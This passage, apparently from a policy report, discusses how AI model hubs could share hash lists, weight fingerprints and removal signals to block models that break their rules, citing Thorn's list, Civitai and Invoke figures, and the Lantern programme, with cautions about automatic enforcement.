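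Checking an account's other uploads can help a hub find more copies. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of CivArchive's files to only 424 accounts on Hugging Face. Two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files.

### Sharing lists between hubs

Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share hashes of models that break their rules and tell each other about removals. A small version of this already exists for models built to produce sexual images of children. Thorn keeps a list of these models' hashes, and Invoke, a company that makes image-generation software, blocks uploads of any model on the list.

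The results so far are mixed. Invoke told Thorn that nobody had ever tried to upload a listed model to its hosted service. Civitai, which uses its own list, reported 380 blocked attempts by April 2025. Much of the difference is probably because Civitai is a platform for distributing models and Invoke isn't. Thorn didn't check either company's figures. An earlier summary by Thorn (2025) gives more than 400 blocked attempts on Civitai by October 2024, so the two totals can't both be right if they count the same thing.

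Hashes take little compute to compare and almost never match the wrong file, but they catch only exact copies. Hubs could also share weight fingerprints, which still match after most fine-tuning or compression, but they would first have to test fingerprinting on image models and adapters. The shared list should stay private, because Civitai's users have shown that a hash can help people find a banned model.

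Technology companies already exchange more varied warnings through Lantern, a programme against child sexual exploitation. When a company finds abuse, it acts on its own platform and can then share a signal, such as an account name or web address, with the other members. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, the programme contributed to more than 350,000 enforcement actions. The consultancy BSR warns that members still need staff to check the signals, and that legal pressure could lead companies to act on every signal automatically, even though the programme is voluntary.

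Acting automatically on another hub's entry would be especially risky for capability reviews, because hubs may use different thresholds and one hub's mistake could remove a harmless model from every site. Each shared entry should therefore include the ability that caused concern, the test used and the result. A hub that receives the entry could hold matching uploads, review them and make its own decision. If the first hub reverses its decision on appeal, it should send the correction as quickly as it sent the warning.
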